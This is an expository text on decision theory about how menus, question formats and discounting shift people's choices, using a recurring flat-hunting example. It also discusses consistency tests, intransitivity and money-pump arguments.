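People may look for clear wins of this kind because they want reasons they can give for a choice. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, used this idea to predict that people should also choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one, because someone unsure which goal matters more can defend it as a compromise.

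Simonson gave 372 students choices between products with two attributes. In one, they chose between an apartment 11 miles away with a condition rating of 90 and one 6 miles away with a rating of 75. The nearer apartment got 50% of the choices. Another group also read about an apartment 1 mile away with a rating of 60, but were told it was no longer available. This put the 6-mile apartment in the middle, and its share was 66%. Since nobody could choose the third apartment, it could affect the result only by changing how people saw the other two.

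Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option. The difference was statistically significant in nine of 11 cases. For example, a $299 television had a share of 48% as the middle option and 23% otherwise.

Simonson also repeated the test with dominated options. A $1.90 beer had a 31% share against a better beer at $2.80. Its share rose to 43% when the menu also included a beer that the $1.90 beer dominated, and fell to 19% when it instead included a beer that the $2.80 beer dominated.

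To test whether people were looking for reasons, he told some students that the class would evaluate their decisions and might ask for justifications. He promised the others confidentiality. As he had predicted, the attraction effect was larger among those who expected an evaluation, by 17 points on average. The compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger, which wasn't significant, although a pilot study with 147 students had found a clear difference. So the evidence that people choose with justifications in mind is stronger for the attraction effect than for the compromise effect.

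The students had rated the importance of each attribute beforehand, so Simonson could control for their tastes in a statistical model. He estimated that, among students whose choices were confidential, an option's odds of being chosen were about 3.2 times as high if it dominated another option and about 1.9 times as high if it was in the middle.

Another explanation of the compromise effect involves no mistake. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes a proposal by Wernerfelt, and by Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer, that consumers know how their tastes compare with other people's better than they know what they want in absolute terms, so they use the menu to infer what others want. A flat-hunter who thinks her tastes are about average might reasonably take the middle flat, assuming that agents show flats suited to their usual clients. This explanation is plausible in a shop, but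 Simonson's students had less need to learn about the market from a menu, because he had told them the range of each attribute across the whole market. They knew, for instance, that calculators had between 6 and 98 functions when they chose among calculators with 16, 24 and 32.

### Choosing and matching

The two effects above come from changing the available options, but preferences can also depend on the question asked. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choosing between two options with matching them, which means filling in a missing number to make them equally good.

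One problem concerned road safety. Programme X would reduce the number of deaths a year to 500 and cost $55 million, while programme Y would reduce it to 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of the people who chose between them took X. Others saw the same table with one number missing, such as the cost of X, and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million implied that X wasn't worth $55 million. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for X.

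X saves 70 more lives than Y for another $43 million, or about $610,000 a life. Most people asked to choose seem to have thought that worth paying, but nearly everyone asked to match filled in a cost that implied it wasn't. Tversky and colleagues' explanation, called the prominence effect, is that people give the more important goal more weight when choosing than when matching. Someone who has to choose can decide on the principle that lives come first, but she can't work out a cost from that principle and has to compare amounts of money and numbers of lives.

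The flat-hunter could do the same. If asked what rent would make A as good as B, she might write €1,300, which implies that she prefers B when A costs €1,400. But when choosing between the two flats, she might still take A if she thinks the commute is the more important goal.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the comparison to other kinds of question. People favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute more often when they chose between options, or said how strongly they preferred one, than when they matched options or stated equivalent amounts of money. Ratings fell in between. This pattern supports the idea that qualitative questions encourage people to reason by priority and quantitative ones encourage them to calculate. Weights derived from a person's answers to trade-off questions may therefore fail to predict their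 choices, even if they answer both kinds of question carefully.

### Side by side or one at a time

Preferences also depend on whether people see the options together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. Among students who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more, though that difference was weak by itself.

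A second study used two applicants for a job programming in a language called KY. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average salaries that students offered.

| Applicant | Salary when seen side by side | Salary when seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70 KY programs, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
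| 10 KY programs, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a grade of 4.9 meant at their own university, but few could say whether 70 programs in two years was a lot. When they rated how clear an idea they had of each on a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. Students who saw both applicants could at least tell that 70 was far more than 10.

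Preferences can also reverse when one option contains everything good in the other. Hsee (1998) used two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When each person saw only one set, the smaller set was rated higher, but people who saw both preferred the larger one. Someone who sees a single set can easily tell whether it is complete, but not whether it has many pieces. A close replication by Vonasch and colleagues (2023) was mostly successful.

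A flat-hunter who reads that a flat uses 110 kWh of heating per square metre a year may care a great deal about low bills and still not know whether that figure is good, so she cannot give the flat an attainment score for that goal. In a list of flats, she can score the figure, and it starts to affect her choice, even though a low bill matters as much to her as before. It would therefore be too simple to call this a change in the goals' weights.

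Some of these reversals fit this account less well than others. In a study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, people judged settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they saw one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Hsee and colleagues say that equality is easy to judge alone and $600 is not. But people know quite well what $600 is worth, so the comparison may also have made it embarrassing to give up $100 just to keep a neighbour from getting more.

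### A formula for background and menu

Tversky and Simonson proposed a model in 1993 for several of these shifts, in *Context-Dependent Preferences*. It starts from a weighted sum and adds a term for how an option compares with the others on the menu:

V(x) = Σ βᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) + θ Σ R(x, y)

The second sum runs over every other option y on the menu. The weights βᵢ depend on the background, which means options the agent has met before. R(x, y) is the relative advantage of x over y:

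R(x, y) = A(x, y) / [A(x, y) + D(x, y)]

A(x, y) is the sum of the amounts by which x is better than y, taken over the goals where x is better. D(x, y) is the sum of the amounts by which x is worse, increased so that a disadvantage counts at least as much as an equal advantage. R is 1 if x dominates y and 0 if y dominates x. θ measures how much these comparisons matter to the agent.

To see how this produces the attraction effect, suppose that someone has already rented C, that disadvantages count double, and that θ is €400. Commutes are worth €10 a minute, as before. A's advantage over B is worth €300 and its disadvantage €400, so R(A, B) = 300/(300 + 800) = 0.27, while R(B, A) = 400/(400 + 600) = 0.40. When E is added, A gains a full point for dominating it. B gains 800/(800 + 600) = 0.57, because it is €800 cheaper than E but has a longer commute.

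| Menu | B's lead over A in the weighted sum | Comparison total for A | Comparison total for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | €100 | 0.27 | 0.40 | B leads by €151 |
| A, B, E | €100 | 1.27 | 0.97 | A leads by €21 |

The compromise effect requires the weight of a disadvantage to grow faster than its size. An extreme option's large disadvantage relative to the opposite extreme then counts heavily against it, while the middle option has only moderate disadvantages relative to either extreme.

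The background affects choice by changing the weights. Suppose the flat-hunter has spent a week looking at flats where each minute off the commute cost €20 more in rent. Taking A over B costs only €13.33 a minute, which now looks cheap, so she gives the commute more weight. After a week of flats where a minute cost €5, the same price looks high. Tversky and Simonson had found this kind of contrast with car tyres, where people were more willing to pay for a longer warranty if it had cost more in an earlier set of options.

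Other models use only the comparisons. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) values an option x by

V(x) = Σₙ Σ xₙ/(xₙ + yₙ)

where xₙ is the amount of the n-th attribute that x has and the inner sum runs over the other options y. If x has three times as much of an attribute as y, it gets ¾ from that comparison and y gets ¼. An eye-tracking study by Noguchi and Stewart in 2014 lends some support to models of this type, because people mostly looked at two options at a time on one attribute. Where people look doesn't settle which formula best describes what they do with the information.

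### Two opposite theories of range

Adding a decoy to the menu often widens the range of the options' scores on a goal. As in the earlier flat-hunter example, a wider range should raise the goal's swing weight but leave the exchange rates between goals unchanged. Two theories in economics hold that a wider range does change the exchange rates, but they disagree about the direction.

Both start from the value uᵢ that the agent would place on each goal in the absence of any distortion, and multiply it by a factor that depends on the goal's range on the menu:

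V(x) = Σ g(Δᵢ)uᵢ(xᵢ)

Δᵢ is the difference in value between the best and worst levels of goal i on the menu. In Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl's focusing model (2013), the weight g rises with this range because large differences attract attention. In Benjamin Bushong, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein's relative-thinking model (2021), g falls with the range because a given difference looks smaller when the range is wider. They also require that g(Δ) × Δ rises with Δ, so that the whole range still counts for more when it is wider.

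For example, let g be √Δ for focusing and 1/√Δ for relative thinking. Among A, B and C, the range is worth €300 for the commute and €400 for rent. The flat-hunter's undistorted rate is €10 a minute. Focusing multiplies it by √(300/400) and relative thinking by √(400/300). She takes A if the resulting rate is above €13.33 and B if it is below.

| Menu | Range of commute and rent | Rate and choice with focusing | Rate and choice with relative thinking |
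|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | €300, €400 | €8.66, takes B | €11.55, takes B |
| A, B, C and E (20 minutes, €1,800) | €300, €800 | €6.12, takes B | €16.33, takes A |
| A, B, C and a flat with a 110-minute commute at B's rent | €900, €400 | €15.00, takes A | €6.67, takes B |

The two theories predict opposite choices when E is on the menu. The €800 spread of rents makes a focusing agent care even more about paying little, while a relative thinker now sees the €400 difference between A and B as small. The relative thinker's error is a milder form of keeping the old weights after E is added, because each euro loses about 29% of its value instead of half.

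In the last row, B dominates the new flat. Relative thinking again favours the option that dominates the decoy, while focusing favours its competitor. In the experiment with beers and cars, decoys that widened the range helped the target by 13 points, which counts against focusing. The result doesn't fit relative thinking neatly either, because widening the range further should have helped the target more but didn't. Douglas Wedell found something similar in 1991. But a 1995 meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee and a 2012 experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer did suggest an effect of range.

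Experiments with dominated options aren't ideal for this purpose, because dominance may attract people for other reasons. Jason Somerville published a more direct test in 2022. In a laboratory, he varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. When a price rise widened the range of prices on the menu, people bought more, as relative thinking predicts.

Choices about time support the focusing model. In 2022, Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues reported that people were willing to work about 22% more than standard models of discounting predict when the overtime was spread over many days and the bonus for it came all at once. In the focusing model, each day is a separate attribute with a small range, so each day's extra work gets little weight and the single large bonus gets a lot.

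Both findings may be right. Somerville's shoppers had to weigh quality against price, while the workers had to keep track of many small costs, which people may overlook for the same reason that they ignore minor goals. If so, the effect of range would depend on the number of attributes. Someone comparing flats by commute and rent is more like the shoppers, because they too are weighing two attributes.

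### Inferring goals from repeated choices

In the experiments so far, researchers assume that each attribute corresponds to one goal. Econometricians who model several goals try to infer the goals from choices instead.

Swait and Marley (2013), in *Probabilistic choice (models) as a result of balancing multiple goals*, start with the fact that people don't always choose the same option from the same menu. They treat this as the result of pursuing several goals at once, and show that the most common statistical model of choice, the multinomial logit, fits this description. A simple case has two goals, a high average value and variety. Let pᵢ be the probability of choosing option i and Vᵢ its value. A standard measure of variety is entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is highest when every option is equally likely. If τ is the weight on variety, the agent chooses the probabilities to maximise

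Σ pᵢVᵢ − τ Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Setting the derivative for each option equal to the same constant, because the probabilities must add up to 1, gives

pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ/τ)

which is the logit formula. For the flats, B is worth €100 more than A and C €30 more. If τ is €50, she takes B 72% of the time, C 18% and A 10%. As τ approaches zero, she always takes B. The same numbers would result if she cared nothing for variety and merely made errors, so the formula by itself is no evidence for the second goal.

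This model also obeys regularity, so it can't produce the attraction effect unless the values or weights depend on the menu. In the models of Marley and Swait (2017), *Goal-based models for discrete choice analysis*, goals can also determine which strategy a person uses, act as constraints, and affect how much mental effort she spends in a given context.

Swait, Jennifer Argo and Lianhua Li applied a model with shifting goal weights to digital cameras in 2018. It grew out of Li's 2013 thesis, *The Role of Antecedent Volition on Consumer Evaluative Processes and Choice Behavior*. In the model, a buyer starts with weights on several goals, then adjusts them according to how far the available cameras can meet each goal. Dellaert and colleagues describe a similar adjustment in the search for a partner, where someone who finds few suitable people may give up on a long-term relationship for now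 and look for something more casual.

The researcher doesn't specify the goals for the model. They can be inferred because the weights shift. Suppose, for example, that the flat-hunter has two goals besides a low rent.

| Goal | Value of a minute off the commute | Value of a square metre |
|---|---|---|
| An easy working day | €16 | €10 |
| Room for guests | €4 | €20 |
| Both, with equal weight | €10 | €15 |
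| Both, with weights of ¾ and ¼ | €13 | €12.50 |

If the weights are always equal, she behaves like someone with fixed rates of €10 and €15, and countless other pairs of goals would fit her choices just as well. But if the weight on an easy working day rises to ¾ on some menus, a minute becomes worth €3 more to her on those menus and a square metre €2.50 less. An analyst who sees the two rates move together across many menus has evidence that they have a common cause. He still can't tell from the movement alone whether the weights went from ½ to ¾ or from ⅓ to ⅔. To tell, he has to assume a rule for how the menu changes the weights, and the goals he infers depend partly on that rule.

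Li checked the goals inferred by the camera model against goals that buyers had reported themselves. The camera model predicted much better than one with several classes of buyer, though Dellaert and colleagues don't say by how much. The model with buyer classes let preferences differ between buyers but not between menus. A fairer test of the goals would compare the camera model with one in which attribute weights also shift with the menu, but not because of goals.

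### Where the effects weaken or disappear

Most of the choices described so far involved a few options with two attributes, often given as numbers. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in 2014 that the attraction effect depends on this format. They usually didn't find the effect when people experienced a product, for example by tasting a drink, or when even one attribute wasn't given as a number. For example, people saw the prices of hotel rooms but judged their quality from photographs. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported many failures to find the effect in the same year, using pictures and verbal descriptions of products.

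Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the decoy works only if people notice that another option dominates it, which a photograph can hide, and don't already have a firm preference between the two non-decoy options. Their original paper had warned that the effect might shrink with more options or attributes for the same reason, so the reply was not only an after-the-fact excuse. But they also conceded that the effect depends a good deal on how people encounter the options. Someone comparing flats in a spreadsheet will see at once that A beats E. After visiting both, she may remember that E had a nicer kitchen, and then E is no longer dominated.

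The effect also appears without made-up scales. Simonson cites two studies that found it with gambles, where people played one of their chosen gambles for real money. He also reports that Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart weakened the effect, but didn't eliminate it, by explaining more fully what the attribute values meant. But in 2021, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett found an average effect of about zero when people chose between real films. People have tastes in films that a table of two numbers doesn't capture, so a decoy influences their choices less.

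The compromise effect has held up better on average. A 2016 meta-analysis by Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha found it across many experiments, though its size varied between studies.

In a 2021 review, Mikhail Spektor, Sudeep Bhatia and Sebastian Gluth tried to explain the conflicting results. They attributed many of the differences to how the options are arranged in space, how concrete the attributes are, and how long people deliberate. Changing these can eliminate or even reverse a context effect. On this view, asking how large the attraction effect is without describing the task is a mistake, because the same flats could produce the effect when listed in a table but not when shown in photographs.

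According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, context affects people's choices more than it affects the prices they are willing to pay. The paper tested an explanation by varying the market value of products that weren't among the options. A flat-hunter who has to name a rent for A will probably think of what other flats in the city cost, so one overpriced flat makes little difference.

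## When shifting choices are inconsistent

A choice that shifts with the context is sometimes a mistake. A flat-hunter who turns down B after a pay rise has done nothing wrong, but she is probably making a mistake if she drops B for A only because the overpriced flat E has come on the market. Economists have two standard tests meant to detect inconsistency from the choices alone.

### Two tests

Contraction consistency, or property alpha, requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu still chooses it when other options are removed. The weak axiom of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, applies to any two menus that contain both x and y. If someone chooses x from one menu, she must not choose y from the other unless she is equally willing to take x.

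Dietrich and List give an example that fails both tests. Someone chooses the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, but chooses the banana when offered only the apple and the banana. Any ranking that explains the first choice must place the apple at least as high as the other two fruits. She would then also be willing to take the apple from the smaller menu, but she isn't.

The tests can disagree when an observer has seen only some of a person's choices. Suppose the person takes B from A, B and C, and takes A from A, B and E. These choices don't violate contraction consistency, because neither menu contains the other. They do violate the weak axiom, because she took B when A was available and A when B was available. If the observer then sees her choose between A and B alone, her choices will violate contraction consistency too, whichever flat she takes.

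Both tests can miss circular preferences. The flat-hunter who counted goals preferred F to G, G to H, and H to F. As long as she sees only two flats at a time, she passes, because no pair appears on more than one menu. She fails once she has to choose from all three, because whichever flat she picks, she prefers one of the others when offered just those two. Testing therefore works best when the observer knows what she picks from every possible menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) point out in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that if she always picks exactly one option, then a single ranking can explain her choices if and only if they satisfy contraction consistency.

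### Consistent with what?

Two statements can contradict each other whatever the speaker wants, but two choices are inconsistent only if they conflict with something the chooser wanted, valued or believed. Taking an apple on one occasion and a banana on another, for example, is not inconsistent in itself. This is why Sen called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, also concludes that it is.

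People can fail the tests for good reasons. Kalai and colleagues mention Sen's example of a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps so as not to seem greedy, and restaurant customers who order the second-cheapest wine because they suspect that the cheapest is undrinkable. They also discuss Luce and Raiffa's 1957 example of a diner who chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. He may take the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to cook steak well.

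People can also pass the tests while acting against their own goals. If the flat-hunter always took the flat that came last by her own exchange rates, a single ranking would explain everything she did. An observer who knew only her choices would have no reason to doubt that explanation, though Kalai and colleagues note that he would doubt it if he could see that her choices made her as badly off as possible.

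When someone's choices fail the test, we therefore need to know what they were trying to do before we can conclude that they made a mistake.

### Were the options really the same?

Someone who fails a test can reply that the options were different each time. For example, the polite guest turned down the last apple but accepted a spare one, which neither test forbids. This reply is often right, but anyone can give it. The person who switched between apple and banana could say that she wanted an apple with a coconut beside it, which she wasn't offered the second time. If an option counts as new whenever the menu changes, no option ever appears twice and nobody can fail.

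In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed a limit on such redescription, which is that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses a similar principle, on which two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. A person may reasonably mind taking the last apple, so taking the last apple and taking a spare one are different outcomes. It is hard to see why anyone should mind whether there was a coconut in the bowl, so its presence does not seem to make the outcomes different.

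Gustafsson applies the principle to a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are not circular, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering is a different option from staying at home when he could visit Rome. Only the first would make him a coward, and he may reasonably care about that.

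Suppose that he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home without being a coward. His preferences then form a circle again, because he prefers staying at home without being a coward to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. He might say that this circle can't matter, since nobody could offer him a choice between mountaineering and staying at home when the only alternative is Rome. Gustafsson replies that the man may care about the cowardice rather than the alternative, and that he could face a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward, for example if he had a sick child to look after.

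Broome's principle requires a view about which preferences are rational. Someone who agrees with David Hume that reason sets no limits on what people may want has no such view, and so cannot use the principle. Broome welcomed this as an argument against Hume. Using the principle also means accepting Sen's point, since the tests now rely on a standard that comes from outside the choices.

A less ambitious reply is to accept people's redescriptions and check whether they also accept what follows from them. Suppose the flat-hunter prefers B to A when E isn't listed and A to B when it is, and says that the listing makes them different flats. If she were indifferent between A with E listed and A without, and likewise for B, her preferences would contradict each other. So for at least one of the two flats, it must matter to her whether someone was advertising E when she signed the lease, and few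 people would say that it did. The polite guest can easily accept that it matters to her whether an apple is the last one, and an observer can check whether she also leaves the last biscuit.

### How many rankings it takes

Another defence is that a person has several rankings and uses each for a different kind of menu. Luce and Raiffa's diner has one ranking for menus with frog's legs and another for menus without. Kalai and colleagues asked how many rankings it takes to explain a person's choices from every possible menu. A ranking explains a choice if it places the chosen option above everything else on that menu.

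For N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough. Let b be an option that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets its own ranking, with that option first and b second. If she chooses an option other than b from some menu, the ranking that starts with that option explains her choice. If she chooses b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and b is the best of those present in the ranking that starts with a missing option.

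Two rankings can therefore explain any choices among A, B and C, so explaining them by two moods is no achievement. But someone choosing among 20 flats could face more than a million menus, and Kalai and colleagues calculated that fewer than one in 500 of the possible patterns of choice would fit 18 rankings or fewer. An observer who can explain all of that person's choices with two rankings has found a real regularity.

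A rule that switches between goals may need two rankings or only one. Suppose the flat-hunter takes the flat with the shortest commute unless it costs more than €1,500, in which case she takes the cheapest. From A and B she takes A, which has the shorter commute. If a flat ten minutes from work then comes up for €1,800, it is too expensive, so she takes B, the cheapest. Switching from A to B violates contraction consistency and requires a second ranking. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a person who does the most moral thing available unless it would harm him too much.

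Now suppose that she takes the flat with the shortest commute if that commute is 30 minutes or less, and otherwise the cheapest flat. A single ranking fits her choices, even though this sounds like the same kind of switch. Flats within 30 minutes come first, in order of commute, and all the others follow in order of rent.

The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices is a poor guide to whether they are being sensible. Explaining a habit of always taking the second-best of N options requires log₂N rankings, rounded up, which is five for 20 options, although people who order the second-cheapest wine are following one simple rule. If a voter always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale, explaining his choices takes nearly as many rankings as there are candidates, and more than 9,400 for 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that he is balancing two opposed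 considerations on every menu. Someone with two goals of equal rank might do the same, and would look very erratic by this count. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is crude, and that the diner's two rankings are convincing partly because it is easy to say when he uses each.

### Small differences that add up

Circular preferences are harder to justify. Tversky tried to produce them in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He began with an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer chooses the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants score 120, 123 and 126 and have six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third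 to the first.

Tversky's experiment used five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances of winning only as the black part of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected some people to choose between neighbours by the prize, but between a and e by the chance of winning.

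Eight of 18 Harvard students showed this pattern in a preliminary session, and he invited them back for five weekly sessions in which they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. He counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. Six of the eight had circular preferences, all in the predicted direction, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another student explained that he went by the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked, he said he did not think this could make his preferences circular, but he was not sure.

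The effect depended on the design of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only six did when the chances were further apart, and only eight when the prizes were closer together. Tversky was testing whether anyone could be led to make circular choices, so the eight participants he selected provide little evidence of how many people would make them without being led.

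The habit can cost people money outside a laboratory. Suppose the flat-hunter ignores differences of up to five minutes in the commute, and moves whenever a flat five minutes further out is €20 a month cheaper. If she values each minute at €10 a month, each move leaves her €30 a month worse off. After six moves she pays €120 a month less but travels half an hour longer each way, which leaves her €180 a month worse off overall. If someone then offered her the first flat again, she would notice the half-hour difference and pay to go back.

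Psychologists still disagree about whether Tversky's students had circular preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) write in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that his conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. A person's order may also vary from one moment to the next. Suppose someone ranks three options x, y, z a third of the time, y, z, x another third, and z, x, y the rest. She will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x two times out of three, even though her preferences are not circular at any moment.

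A changing order could nearly explain the choices of the student with the 15%. That student chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time. These add up to 130%, so a changing order would have to place both a above d and d above e at least 30% of the time. The student should then have chosen a over e at least six times in 20, but did so only three times. Someone with a true rate of 30% would choose a three times or fewer in about one in nine series of 20 choices, so the shortfall is weak evidence of a real circle.

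In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered data from Tversky and others and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences. Birnbaum (2010) tested rules like the employer's on choices between gambles and found few people whose choices fitted any of them. Butler and Pogrebna, however, often found circular preferences with specially designed lotteries, as well as systematic violations of contraction consistency. Their lotteries work like a set of dice in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first, so the circular preferences don't depend on people overlooking small differences. Both sides could be right if few people follow Tversky's rule but some other sets of options do produce circular preferences.

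### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose the weight the flat-hunter gives to commuting depends on how much the commutes from two flats differ. She values each minute saved at €10 when the difference is less than half an hour, and at €15 when it is half an hour or more, because a gap that large catches her attention.

| Comparison | Value of the shorter commute | Difference in rent | Preference |
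|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 × €15 = €450 | €400 | A by €50 |
| B and C | 15 × €10 = €150 | €220 | B by €70 |
| C and A | 15 × €10 = €150 | €180 | C by €30 |

She lives in flat A and pays €1,400 a month. A letting agent offers to let her exchange flats, and each exchange permanently adds €20 to her monthly rent. She moves from A to C, then to B, then back to A, because each exchange seems to her worth more than the extra €20. She now pays €1,460 for the flat she started in. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump.

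She can avoid this loss if she knows about all three offers in advance. She can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would put her back in A with a higher rent. She prefers to stay in C, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has then paid €20 for a flat she prefers to A by €30.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a scheme that works even on people who look ahead, provided that the exploiter is persistent. It also had to assume that they would trust themselves to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed that assumption. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the exploiter asks for the money first. The agent tells the flat-hunter exactly what he will do:

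1. He offers to leave her alone in A for an extra €20 a month.
2. If she refuses, he offers her B in exchange for A.
3. If she refuses that too, he offers her C in exchange for A. He makes no more offers after this one, or after any that she accepts.

She reasons backwards. At the third offer she would take C, which she prefers to A. At the second she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is in effect choosing between A at €1,420 and B at €1,000. She still prefers A, by €30, so she pays. Yet she could have kept A for €1,400 by refusing all three offers.

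To conclude from this that her preferences are irrational, one needs the following premises:

1. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and keeps these preferences throughout.
2. She prefers each option by some margin, so she would pay at least a little to get it.
3. What it is rational to do at each offer depends only on what can still happen.
4. At every offer she can reach without choosing irrationally, she acts on her preferences and trusts herself to do so later.
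5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
6. Someone could make these offers.
7. If certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The last premise is bold, since hardly anyone will ever meet such an agent. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that being rational shouldn't depend on luck. He doesn't claim that circular preferences harm people in practice. Rabinowicz questioned whether someone who can be exploited must be irrational.

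She could also say that buying A for €1,420 when she could have had it for €1,400 is a worse outcome than simply buying A for €1,420, because she hates overpaying. This is another redescription, and Gustafsson again holds that rationality requires her to be indifferent between the two outcomes. That requirement is less obvious here than in the coconut case, because many people do hate overpaying and it isn't clear that they shouldn't.

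Finally, she could resolve to refuse all three offers and stick to that. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how such a resolution might work and rejects them all. On one account, she follows the plan against her preference and turns down C at the third offer, although she prefers it by €30. Gustafsson considers this irrational. On another, the resolution changes her preferences, so she now prefers A to C. But then she escapes by giving up her circular preferences, which suggests something was wrong with them. On a third, she cannot accept the offers once she has resolved to refuse them. But then she could bind herself at the start, an option the original problem didn't include.

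The first of these accounts deserves more sympathy than Gustafsson gives it. At the third offer, the flat-hunter can see that her plan has saved her €20 a month, and she may think that such a plan should outrank a preference that depends on which flats she is comparing. Gustafsson answers that the saving gives her no reason to continue, because she has already avoided paying and can now have C. If that is right, someone who trusts her plan more than her preference probably shouldn't describe it as her preference.

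The argument doesn't cover preferences that change between choices. Suppose the flat-hunter pays €20 to move from B to A after a pay rise, and another €20 to move back after losing her job. She has spent €40 and is back at B, but each move suited her circumstances at the time.

### Fixed weights and different discount rates

Someone whose weights never change can still reverse her choices if delay reduces the value of one goal faster than that of another. Suppose she gives two goals equal weight. Each year of waiting multiplies the value to her of a unit of the first goal by 0.9, and of a unit of the second by 0.5. She can have 10 units of the second goal at some date, or 8 units of the first a year later.

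| Date of the earlier option | 10 units of the second goal | 8 units of the first goal, a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 7.2 |
| In one year | 5 | 6.48 |
| In three years | 1.25 | 5.25 |

Suppose someone wants both to save for a deposit and to live comfortably. Three years ahead, she plans to save, but when the time comes she spends the money on comfort.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how harmful this inconsistency can be. The paper is mainly about designing artificial agents, but its example is a procrastinator who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a daily discount factor of 0.5, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and has a daily discount factor of 0.9.

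| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The procrastinator plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. The next day the table is the same, so the procrastinator plays again, and this repeats forever. This leads to the worst of the four plans, even without anyone exploiting the procrastinator.

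Pitis proves that fixed weights can't prevent this in general. He requires an overall preference that obeys the standard axioms for choice under risk and is indifferent between two options whenever every goal is. By a theorem of John Harsanyi's, such a preference must be a weighted sum with the same weights at all times. He also requires dynamic consistency, which means that today's preference about tomorrow's choice matches tomorrow's own preference. Together these conditions imply that

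wᵢγᵢ = wᵢγ

for every goal i, where wᵢ is the goal's weight, γᵢ its discount factor and γ the overall discount factor. If no weight is zero, every γᵢ equals γ, so all the goals must have the same discount factor.

The solution is to multiply each weight by its goal's discount factor after every period. After three years, the saver's weights are 0.9³ = 0.729 for the first goal and 0.5³ = 0.125 for the second. The comfort is then worth 10 × 0.125 = 1.25 and the saving 7.2 × 0.729 = 5.25, just as in her original plan, so she saves. She now gives the first goal nearly six times as much weight as the second, after starting with equal weights. This change keeps her to her plan, though an analyst who compared her weights might conclude that she had changed her mind.

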